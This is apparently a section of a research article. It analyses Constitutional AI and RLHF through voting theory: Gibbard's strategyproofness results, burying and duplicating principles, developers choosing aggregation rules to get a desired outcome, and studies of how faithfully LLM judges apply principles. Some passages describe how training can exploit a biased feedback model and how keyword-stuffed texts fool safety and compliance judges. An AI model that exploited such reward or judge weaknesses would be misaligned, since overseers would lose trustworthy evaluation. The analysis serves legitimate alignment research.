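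Training does not automatically follow an order of priority written into a constitution. If the developer draws one principle at random for each label, every principle decides the same share of labels on average, whatever its rank. If the feedback model receives the whole document and gives one verdict, the stated order may influence that verdict, but the model is not guaranteed to apply it strictly. Lexical priority requires a procedure that consults the principles separately and in order.

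## What Gibbard's theorems imply, and who could manipulate the vote

Arrow's theorem concerns how ballots are combined, whether or not they are honest. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite asked whether a voting rule can leave voters with no reason to misreport their preferences. With three or more alternatives, very few rules can. Constitutional AI uses one of them, random dictatorship, to choose its labels, but the guarantee no longer holds once a reward model is fitted to those labels. Principles have no interests and cannot lie, so any manipulation would have to come from the people and models that write, weight and apply them.

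### Which rules are strategyproof

Suppose a voting rule takes a ranking from each voter and always names one winner, without using chance. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that if such a rule has at least three possible winners, and no fixed voter always gets its favourite among them, then a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Satterthwaite proved the same result independently.

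The two-winner exception covers a single training label. In a majority vote between two responses, a false ballot can only help the response the voter likes less. The vote on a label is therefore strategyproof whether the developer draws one principle at random or takes a majority.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the analysis to rules that turn ballots into probabilities. He calls such a rule manipulable if a voter could raise their expected utility by casting a false ballot, for some set of utilities that fits their true ranking. Every rule that is not manipulable, or strategyproof, is then a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either only one voter has any influence or only two fixed alternatives can win.

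One of Gibbard's examples draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. For the question about wine and sleeping pills, this would choose the cautious response A two thirds of the time and the informative response B one third. But if there were a fourth response, D, which every principle ranked below the muddled response C, the vote would be between C and D one time in six. C would then win, even though every principle prefers B to C.

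With three or more possible responses and strict rankings, a strategyproof rule that never chooses a response all voters rank below another must be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter by lot and follows that voter's first choice. Voters may have unequal chances of being drawn, but the ballots cannot affect those chances. If the rule must also never return a lottery when all voters would prefer some other lottery, only an ordinary dictatorship remains. Gibbard listed random dictatorship among his "unattractive examples".

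The theorem assumes that voters never rank two alternatives equally. Gibbard points out that lexical priority, where a second voter breaks the first one's ties, is strategyproof but belongs to neither of his two kinds of rule. Principles often produce ties because many have no bearing on a given pair. If the drawn principle is indifferent between B and C and a coin decides, C can win even though no principle prefers it to B and some prefer B. The developer could instead draw further principles until one breaks the tie. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) notes that this procedure is still strategyproof and avoids such results. But once ties are allowed, no version of random dictatorship is both strategyproof and efficient in a stronger sense that concerns the lottery as a whole.

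### How the reward model makes a false ballot pay

The protection against false ballots could extend beyond the label to the response a user receives. Suppose a system answered each user by randomly drawing two of the three responses and one principle, then returning the response that principle prefers. Each response's chance would be proportional to its Borda score, which gives A 40%, B 47% and C 13%. If one cautious principle falsely ranked the responses A, C, B instead of A, B, C, B would fall to 40% and C would rise to 20%. A would stay at 40%, so the false ballot would only shift probability from B to C, which that principle actually ranks lower.

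A reward model followed by reinforcement learning favours the response with the highest Borda score more than proportionally. A voter can therefore help their favourite by lowering a rival's score, which is called burying. The table shows the effect of burying when the untrained model writes the three responses equally often and the training strength β is 3.

| Cautious principles that rank A, C, B | Borda scores (A, B, C) | Share of output (A, B, C) |
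|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 7, 2 | 28%, 71%, 1% |
| One | 6, 6, 3 | 48%, 48%, 4% |
| Two | 6, 5, 4 | 61%, 27%, 12% |
| Three | 6, 4, 5 | 61%, 12%, 27% |

If all three cautious principles bury B, A wins instead of B. A single false ballot is enough to tie A with B. A voter that values A at 1 and C at 0 gains from casting that ballot if it values B below about 0.86. With β at 1, the voter gains only if it values B below about 0.33, so stronger training makes burying more attractive.

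Burying can also go too far. The third false ballot does not help A, and it raises C's share of the output above a quarter, even though every honest ballot ranked C below B. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that human annotators also have an incentive to misreport, because standard preference learning counts Borda scores. Majority labels would not remove the problem in general, since Gibbard's 1973 theorem also covers the Copeland rule once it has a fixed way to break ties.

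### What strategyproof learning costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a training method must give up to remove the incentive to lie. In its model, k people each label a set of comparisons, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A strategic person labels as if their weights were different. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across all k people.

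They show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. Under one of them, a single dissenter can make the trained model almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the dissenter, cares about. But strategyproof methods can also serve the group badly, achieving at most 1/k of the best possible average in the worst case. The proof converts the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule either has a dictator or allows at most two outcomes. A dictator may want what everyone else dislikes, and if only two outcomes are possible, both may be nearly worthless.

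Random dictatorship among principles has the same drawback. Suppose that under each of five principles, a different response scores 1, a shared compromise scores 0.99, and everything else scores 0. Following one randomly drawn principle gives an average score of 0.2 across the five, while the compromise averages 0.99.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a training method that uses medians to limit manipulation. In the example from Conitzer and colleagues with honest scores of 3, 6 and 6, a false 0 from the first rater lowers the mean but leaves the median at 6. The method fits separate weights for each person and takes the median weight on each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. The more comparisons a person labels, the less they can gain by lying, provided that those comparisons cover the features well.

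Part of this carries over to principles. A developer knows which principle produced each label and could fit separate weights for each principle, but the guarantee is weaker. The bound on the loss in average reward includes a term that grows with √(d/k), where d is the number of features and k the number of voters. With human voters, a developer can shrink this term by recruiting more people, but a constitution has perhaps a few dozen principles, while an embedding can have thousands of dimensions. The method also assumes that a model can vary each feature independently. If helpfulness and harmlessness were two of the features, a request for dangerous instructions could break that assumption, because there may be no response that scores highly on both.

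### Who could cast a false ballot

The people who propose or word principles come closest to being ordinary strategic voters. Someone who wants A to win could replace "choose the less harmful response" with "choose the response that is harder for a user to act on". C is too muddled to act on easily, so the new wording would rank the responses A, C, B and bury B. The author might sincerely believe in the new wording, though, and nobody could tell from the text whether they did.

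Bai and colleagues reworded some of their principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory responses, and report that this seemed to improve the model, though they give no measurements. They were trying to correct a fault and described the change openly. The case shows that rewording principles can change a model's behaviour, but not that anyone has done this deceptively.

Manipulating principles is less precise than manipulating individual labels, because a human rater can lie about a single comparison but a principle applies to every prompt that draws on it. Wording that buries B here might favour incomprehensible answers to questions about cooking. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters have less incentive to manipulate when they do not know the other ballots or the rule, but add that nobody can rely on this ignorance. Publishing the constitution and training method would remove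 most of it.

A developer who sets the weights can manipulate the result without casting false ballots. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, observes that designers often have several ethically defensible ways to combine values and could pick one because it gives the result they want. In the wine example, a developer who prefers B can label with randomly drawn principles, and one who prefers A can take majority votes. There are respectable arguments for both methods. Strategyproofness does not prevent this kind of manipulation, because it only limits what voters can gain under a fixed rule and does not constrain whoever chooses the rule.

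Baum writes about AI systems that follow the combined values of a society. He supports his argument with political examples such as gerrymandering, and says that few of these AI systems exist outside research. His examples show why and how a developer might rig a constitution, but not that any developer has done so. In the experiments that refitted Claude's constitution as a weighted sum, changing the weights did change a model's behaviour in the intended direction, though the researchers changed them openly.

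The feedback model has the most power because it fills in every ballot, whereas Gibbard's theorems assume that each voter controls only one ballot. If the model puts the same response first on every ballot, any rule that satisfies Pareto optimality must choose that response. Therefore, no choice of voting rule can guard against a biased feedback model.

The evidence so far, such as the contradictory repeat votes in the majority-voting experiments, suggests error rather than strategic voting. Random errors partly cancel out over many labels, but a consistent bias, such as favoring long answers, would affect every principle's ballots. Baum also warns of adversarial inputs, which are texts altered so that a system misclassifies them. Ordinary training could produce similar texts without an attacker, since it rewards whatever the feedback model overrates. A developer could look for both problems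 by having an unrelated model fill in the same ballots and having people check a sample of the disagreements.

### Copies of a principle

Adding principles can be more effective than falsifying them. In the earlier example, adding two more copies of a helpfulness principle gives B a four-to-three majority over A and cuts the share of randomly drawn labels that favour A from 60% to 43%.

Adding copies of a principle can also help A. If someone adds two further cautious principles that rank the responses A, B, C, the Borda scores become 10 for A, 9 for B and 2 for C. With β at 3, A's share of the output rises from 28% to about 67%, a larger share than two buried ballots produce, while B's share falls to about 33% and C's to 0.2%. Unlike burying, this doesn't require any ballot to misreport a principle's ranking.

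Random dictatorship resists false ballots but has no defence against copies, and the median is vulnerable to them too. If two more raters repeat the score of 3 in the earlier example, the scores are 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median drops from 6 to 3. Lexical priority does resist copies, because a copy placed below its original is indifferent wherever the original is and so never decides anything. Copying a sentence is even easier than copying software, which Baum worries someone could do to mass-produce AI systems that count as members of society.

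Duplicates can also arise without anyone trying to manipulate the vote. Two of the sixteen principles in the 2022 Constitutional AI experiment are nearly identical, for example. But similar wording doesn't show how often two principles give the same verdict. Bai and colleagues suggest, as future work, generating labels for dozens of kinds of behaviour and studying how the resulting reward models correlate. The same test would measure overlap between principles. If the verdicts of sixteen principles had an average correlation of 0.5, their average would vary as much as the average of about 1.9 independent principles, which is 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.5).

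One remedy is to merge similar principles, as the organisers of Collective Constitutional AI did by hand. Merging true duplicates does little harm, but merging principles that sometimes disagree puts the conflict inside a single principle, and the feedback model then resolves it without a stated rule. Merging all the principles would leave one general principle. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* tested roughly that, using the instruction to do what is best for humanity, and concluded that both general and specific principles have value.

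A developer could instead weight principles by distinctness, dividing each one's vote by the number of principles that behave like it, so that three copies would share one vote. But it is hard to decide what counts as behaving alike. On the wine question alone, the three cautious principles are identical, and so are the two helpfulness principles, so the vote between A and B would become a one-to-one tie. Yet harmlessness and honesty are different standards that happen to agree here, and their agreement should arguably count for more than a single vote. Measuring similarity over many prompts helps, but an author could disguise a copy by making it differ on prompts that matter little. Rewordings are also useful, because averaging over them reduces the feedback model's errors in reading any one version.

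### Ethical theories that vote tactically

If a developer built an agent to pursue a principle, that agent could vote strategically. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built such agents for ethical theories. They asked how an artificial agent should act when its designers are unsure which theory is right. Each theory has a credence, the designers' degree of belief in it, and its influence should depend on that credence, not on the units in which it measures right and wrong.

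The experiments use small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. In the classic version, the agent can divert it towards one bystander. Other versions let the agent push a large man onto the tracks, in one case after lying to a guard, or trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the simple deontology in these experiments counts only harm that the agent causes.

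Under the first method, Nash voting, each theory is represented by a neural network with a budget of votes. At every step, the network uses part of its budget to vote for or against each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The networks are trained against each other, and each is optimized for the best results by its own theory's standard.

This produced tactical voting. In the classic trolley problem, both theories cast all their votes for their favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the tracks. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row and didn't know the stakes of the second, the theories saved some votes, and the number of people began to affect the outcome. A version with three options revealed another failure.

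| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a natural compromise when X is large, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. The agent sometimes did choose it when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced. Ecoffet and Lehman also found that training was unstable, and they suggest, but did not test, that a theory might create high-stakes situations to exhaust a rival's budget.

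Their second method, variance voting, eliminates tactical voting. They observe that a theory's true preferences, unlike a person's, can in principle be computed. The method estimates how good each action is by each theory's standard, divides each theory's estimates by their typical spread, and adds the results weighted by credence. It chose the compromise when credences were close, its choices changed with the number of people at risk, and it satisfies Pareto optimality.

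But it fails IIA. Neither theory would choose doomsday, but making it available often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The utilitarian scores are −1 for diverting, −X for doing nothing and −300 for doomsday, while the deontological scores are −1, 0 and −10. In a simplified version with one decision and X spread evenly from 1 to 10, adding doomsday makes the utilitarian spread about 54 times larger and the deontological spread only 9 times larger, so utilitarianism loses most of its influence over the choice between diverting and doing nothing. Standardising rule scores within a group of responses causes the same problem in language model training.

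These were qualitative results from one training run per variant in very simple worlds, but they show that whether principles vote tactically depends on how the system is designed. In Constitutional AI, no agent tries to win on behalf of a principle, so the method avoids the tactics of Nash voting as long as the feedback model judges honestly.

Ecoffet and Lehman also considered random dictatorship, in which each theory's chance of being chosen to decide equals its credence. This method can never choose a compromise that no theory ranks first, and it gives fringe theories occasional control. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% ranks a catastrophic action first and the agent draws afresh for each decision, there is about a 63% chance that the theory will decide at least once in 1,000 decisions. In Constitutional AI, such a principle would instead decide about 0.1% of the labels, and the fitted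 reward would average them with the rest. This averaging makes it possible to gain from a false ballot, but it also guards against occasional control by a fringe principle.

Splitting a theory into variants can also change the result. Suppose deontology has a credence of 40% and utilitarianism 60%, each theory spends a budget equal to its credence, and a vote's strength is the square root of the amount spent. Utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If deontology is then split into two variants with credences of 20% each, their combined vote is 2 × √0.2, or 0.89, and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards, so that variants with the same preferences together have as much influence as the original theory. A constitution could likewise give each standard a fixed total weight, however many sentences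 express it, although someone would still have to decide which sentences express the same standard.

### MacAskill's Borda proposal

Some ethical theories rank actions without specifying how much better one is than another. Ecoffet and Lehman report that the philosopher William MacAskill, in his 2014 doctoral thesis on normative uncertainty, proposed using Borda scores to turn these rankings into numbers. Weighting the scores by credence in each theory then produces a vote among the theories.

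A reward model trained on randomly drawn principles ranks responses by the same rule. If each principle is drawn with probability equal to the developer's credence in it, the share of labels each response wins is its credence-weighted Borda score, up to a constant, and an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by that share. MacAskill recommends this rule as a way to handle moral uncertainty, whereas in Constitutional AI it is a by-product of the loss function.

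The weights mean different things in the two cases. Credence measures how likely a theory is to be correct, and rival theories cannot all be correct. But a developer can be certain that helpfulness and harmlessness both matter and still have to decide how much weight to give each.

In the wine example, let c be the total weight of the cautious principles. With honest ballots, A's weighted score is 2c and B's is 2 − c, so A beats B only if c is above two thirds. If the cautious principles' ballots bury B by ranking it last, B's score falls to 2 − 2c and C's becomes 1, so A wins if c is above one half. Moral theories don't vote strategically, but a person who writes down a theory's ranking could bury its rivals.

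## How principle voters differ from the human raters of RLHF

Most social choice work on language models concerns human raters. Some of its criticisms of RLHF apply equally to principles, because the mathematics is the same whether the voters are people or principles. Others depend on the voters being people, with welfare, rights and separate minds.

### The criticism of RLHF

RLHF fits one reward model to labels from many raters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a short summary of results that Ge and colleagues published under the same title, Micha (2025) points out that this treats each label as a noisy reading of a truth that all raters share. That assumption is more reasonable when raters disagree about whether a sum is correct, because some of them have made a mistake, than when they disagree about how frankly a chatbot should discuss drugs, because they may hold different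 values. In the ideal case, the reward model resolves such disagreements by Borda score, although nobody chose that rule. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists giving less weight to minority groups among the known effects of RLHF.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies two impossibility theorems to RLHF. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that no "unique" voting rule can align AI systems while respecting democratic norms. The theorem shows that no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, but a developer who relaxes one of them has many rules to choose from. Mishra also wants developers to publish their voting rules, because two companies whose raters have the same preferences could train different models by using different rules, and that reason still holds.

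The other theorem, by Amartya Sen, concerns individual rights. If at least two people must each have the final say on some private matter, no rule can guarantee this for every profile and also respect unanimity. Mishra's example has two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. If A has the final say between 1 and 2, and B between 2 and 3, then 1 must beat 2 and 2 must beat 3. But both raters prefer 3 to 1, so every statement loses to another. Mishra concludes that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but the theorem shows only that some profiles produce such conflicts.

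Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 60% of users get a utility of 0.6 from response A and 0.5 from B, while the other 40% get 0 from A and 1 from B. A wins a majority vote, but its average utility is 0.36 and B's is 0.70. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this kind of loss. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

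Inconsistent choices can reveal some of the missing information. Gölz and colleagues assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, where η again measures how reliable the choices are. When η is 5, the larger group in the example picks A only 62% of the time because its members barely prefer it, while the smaller group almost always picks B. A wins about 38% of all comparisons, so B correctly comes out ahead. When η is 50, the larger group picks A more than 99% of the time, and A wins about 60% of all comparisons.

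The limit of about η/2 mentioned earlier holds for large η. For any η, if each user labels only one pair, every method has a distortion of at least

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This limit is about 1.1 when η is 1, 2.5 when η is 5 and 5 when η is 10. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it, even when the trained model must stay close to the original one. Under the same constraint, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with η. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups of users by letting a model answer different groups differently. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, this method reduced average distortion in the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08.

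### What becomes easier when principles vote

Unanimity quickly becomes rare as the number of voters grows. If each voter independently has a 90% chance of favouring the same response in a pair, five voters will all favour it on about 59% of pairs, and a hundred voters on about one pair in 38,000.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement among the 21 statements that researchers had supplied to start the Collective Constitutional AI vote. The researchers behind the paper took pairs of responses from two public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and asked GPT-4o to judge each pair under each principle, with the option of no preference. In about 80 to 85% of pairs, no two principles conflicted. Either at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, which the paper calls consensus, or no principle favoured either response.

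Pareto optimality, as defined earlier, applies only when every principle has a preference, which is rare with 21 principles on such varied subjects. A developer whose principles can abstain would need a stronger axiom, under which one response must rank above another if at least one principle prefers it and none prefers the other. The table shows how often people and models chose against a consensus.

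| Who chose | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The reward models' figures resemble the violations of unanimity that Hollender and Kraiczy study, but the training data offers a simpler explanation. These models learned from human labels that opposed the principles' consensus at least as often as the models do, and nobody had asked the annotators to follow these 21 principles. GPT-4o's figure is so low because GPT-4o also supplied the principles' verdicts. Repeating the count on a reward model trained on principle labels would be a better test for violations of unanimity.

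Developers can also collect much more information from a principle than from a rater. With five principles and four responses, a feedback model can compare every pair of responses under every principle in 30 judgments, and the developer can repeat them at any time. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that takes a written principle and scores any number of responses by it, which amounts to a complete ballot.

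Complete ballots matter because much distortion comes from pooling single comparisons by different people. Gölz and colleagues note that if one person compared each pair many times, a Bradley-Terry fit could recover that person's utilities up to a constant, and the distortion would disappear. A feedback model can supply such data for each principle, but the fit recovers the model's confidence rather than the importance of each difference. RLHF could also narrow the gap with principle voters, since Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population.

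Unequal weights are also easier to justify for principles than for human raters. Mishra holds that a truly democratic procedure gives every rater the same weight. But overruling a principle does not wrong it, so a developer can give a principle about harmlessness three times the weight of one about evasiveness if the effects on users justify it. Sen's theorem loses its moral force for the same reason. It would still apply if a developer gave two principles the final say over particular pairs of alternatives, but the developer could withdraw that authority without violating anyone's rights.

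Human labels also imply unequal weights, although nobody writes them down. Buyl and colleagues estimated these weights by treating each conflict between two principles as a match, won by the principle that agreed with the human label, and then computing chess-style ratings. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty ranked highest. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest, partly because this part of the dataset focuses on avoiding harm.

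A developer who keeps each principle's ballots can publish them with the rule and weights, and can recount them under another rule without collecting new labels. This would satisfy Mishra's demand for disclosure, but only for the reward. In Buyl and colleagues' tests, two reward models trained on HH-RLHF ordered 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. The language models trained with those rewards differed on 71% and 44%, slightly more than before the training. The language models' figures come from asking them which response was better, so they do not measure how the models' own writing changed.

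### What is lost

Distortion measures lost welfare, but principles have no welfare. A developer could instead score how well each response satisfies each principle, then compare the chosen response's weighted average score with the highest achievable. This requires the principles' scores to share a unit, so whoever decides how to convert between them also decides what counts as a loss. Another option is to keep measuring users' welfare and treat the principles as stand-ins for it. In that case no voting rule can limit the distortion, because if a constitution omits something users care about, every principle may favour a response that is almost worthless to users.

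Giving different users different answers can resolve disagreements between users, but not conflicts between principles. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half the users value only one response and half value only another. Any fixed policy achieves an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that knows each user's group achieves 1. But when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, both principles apply to the same answer to the same user.

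A vote among principles also does not establish consent, because no person has voted. RLHF in practice has only a slightly better claim to consent. Mishra reports that OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its researchers, and that about half were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, so they did not represent the model's users. A company using RLHF could recruit more representative raters. With principles, any consent has to come from how people choose the principles and the rule for combining them. An and Du call a constitution "itself a social choice object" for this reason.

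Principle voters' errors are also less independent than those of human raters. Different raters make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, whereas one feedback model fills in every principle's ballot. Even separate models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on the same 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was worth about 3.5 independent judges. The models in these panels all answered the same question about each item, whereas a feedback model answers a different question for each principle, so the figures are only a rough guide to errors across principles.

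The halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others, is a closer parallel. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve language models scored essays on several traits, and the trait scores had an average correlation of 0.26 after the effect of overall essay quality was removed. Human raters show halo effects too, and the comparison between people and models reversed when both scored the same traits.

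*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model's verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria it judges at the same time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its judges consider one criterion at a time by default. This helps, but a general impression of the response could still influence every verdict, so some of the agreement among the 21 principles may only reflect GPT-4o's overall opinion of the response.

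### How faithfully models apply a stated principle

If a feedback model is applying a principle, reversing the principle should reverse the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a health benchmark. The researchers kept the responses the same and had a small language model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs in the Gemma condition and 32.2% in the LLaMA condition. Faulty rewrites may explain some of the failures but probably not most, since the researchers checked the rewrites by hand.

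Rewording a principle without changing its meaning should not change the verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four safety judges records of AI agents' behaviour and reworded the policy they had to apply. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes expected from random variation. Between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases. The judges reacted about as strongly to rewording as to real changes in the policy.

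*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found a similar weakness in numerical grading. The researchers reversed the numbers on a scale but kept the description of each level, so that 1 might mean "excellent" and 5 "poor". They then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement was no higher than when the judge repeated the original task.

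Models can also wrongly judge that a text complies with a principle because it uses the principle's vocabulary. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) tested a model with 120 billion parameters on two principles used by the UK's financial regulator. When the researchers stuffed the texts with relevant keywords, the model's accuracy on one principle, the Consumer Duty, fell from 74% to 27%. The benchmark had only 28 adversarial scenarios, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Like the adversarial inputs discussed earlier, such texts could arise from ordinary training.

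These experiments suggest that a ballot labelled "harmlessness" can partly reflect the response's overall quality, its vocabulary or the wording of the instructions. They cover different tasks and models, so they do not give a general error rate for feedback models. Before counting such ballots as votes, a developer could check how the feedback model's judgments change when each principle is reversed or reworded.

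### Principles as reasons

Comparing principles to voters faces a deeper objection, even if the feedback model is perfectly faithful. A voter has a ranking and usually a fixed weight, but legal theorists often describe principles differently. Buyl and colleagues cite the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that rules apply in an all-or-nothing way, while principles have a "dimension of weight" and have to be balanced against one another. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models to judges and cites H. L. A. Hart's view that courts balance competing interests in light of the circumstances when rules and precedents do not settle a case.

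Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes a similar argument about AI from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. A principle's requirements become definite only in a particular case, so people who follow the same principle can reasonably reach different decisions. On this view, principles are reasons that someone has to interpret and weigh, and counting them as votes leaves out that step, which is the most important one.

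Much of this is compatible with voting. Each prompt has its own ballots, so a principle can favour a detailed answer to one question and a short answer to another. The weights can also vary by type of request, as they did in OpenAI's rule-based rewards.

Principles that change one another's meaning are harder to account for. Detail makes first-aid instructions better but makes instructions for producing a poisonous gas worse. If harmlessness determines whether detail counts for or against a response, a helpfulness ballot that ignores harm measures the wrong thing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes a related fault in simple weighted sums, which credit a response for meeting one criterion even when it fails another that must be met for the first to count. A developer could write a conditional principle, such as "choose the more detailed response unless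 the details could help someone cause harm". But the feedback model would then weigh detail against harm within a single ballot, and no voting rule would describe how it did so.

Human ratings also suggest that criteria are not independent of the final judgment. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examined 2,707 comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset that includes scores on separate criteria. Raters' overall choices contradicted their own scores in 0.6% of cases, but contradicted other raters' average scores in 28.8%. Raters may interpret the criteria differently, or they may adjust their scores to fit a choice they have already made.

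If weights can change freely from case to case, the voting analysis constrains the result only when the principles are unanimous. In the earlier example about a wasps' nest, each response can be justified by choosing suitable weights.

Legal systems limit this freedom by requiring judges to treat similar cases alike and to give reasons that others can review. In voting terms, treating similar cases alike is a weaker version of strong neutrality that applies only to cases that are similar in relevant ways, and people can still disagree about which cases those are.

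Existing data do not show how much the proper weights vary. Buyl and colleagues found that no principle always prevailed or always lost in the human labels, as the objection predicts. But annotators would produce the same pattern if they had different fixed weights or if they took account of the size of each difference. Principles conflicted in only 15 to 20% of pairs, so their weights matter only for those comparisons, although every ballot depends on how the principles are interpreted.

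### Why some rule still decides

One reply to the objection is that any pipeline that gives each response a single reward resolves every conflict somehow, because the reward either places one response above the other or ties them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* warns that language models silently settle trade-offs that a rubric leaves open, and evaluates the models under a rule that requires deferral when criteria conflict. Even if a developer leaves the deferred pairs out of the training data, the reward model still scores both responses, using what it learned from other pairs. A model could also ask the user a clarifying question, as Razeghi notes, but that question is a response and receives a reward too.

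This reply shows that each conflict gets settled, but not that a voting rule settles it. A voting rule always gives the same result for the same ballots. Suppose that on two prompts, harmlessness favours the first response and helpfulness favours the second, by the same margins. If the reward model scores the first response higher on one prompt and the second higher on the other, no voting rule can explain both results. Anyone with the ballots can still check Pareto optimality pair by pair. But IIA, anonymity and strategyproofness concern how the result depends on the ballots, so they do not apply in their usual form if the same ballots can give different results.

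The reply is strongest for methods that consult each principle separately. If a developer draws a principle at random, takes a majority vote or adds up scores, the ballots determine the labels or their probabilities. The objection from reasons then criticizes the method for weighing principles too rigidly, rather than the description of it as a vote.

If a feedback model instead reads the whole constitution and gives one verdict, the idea that its principles vote is only a hypothesis. A developer could test it by collecting a separate vote on each pair of responses under each principle, grouping the pairs with the same votes and margins, and checking whether the model's overall verdicts match within each group. If they often differ, the model may be sensibly weighing the principles case by case, or it may be inconsistent. People would have to examine individual cases to tell which.
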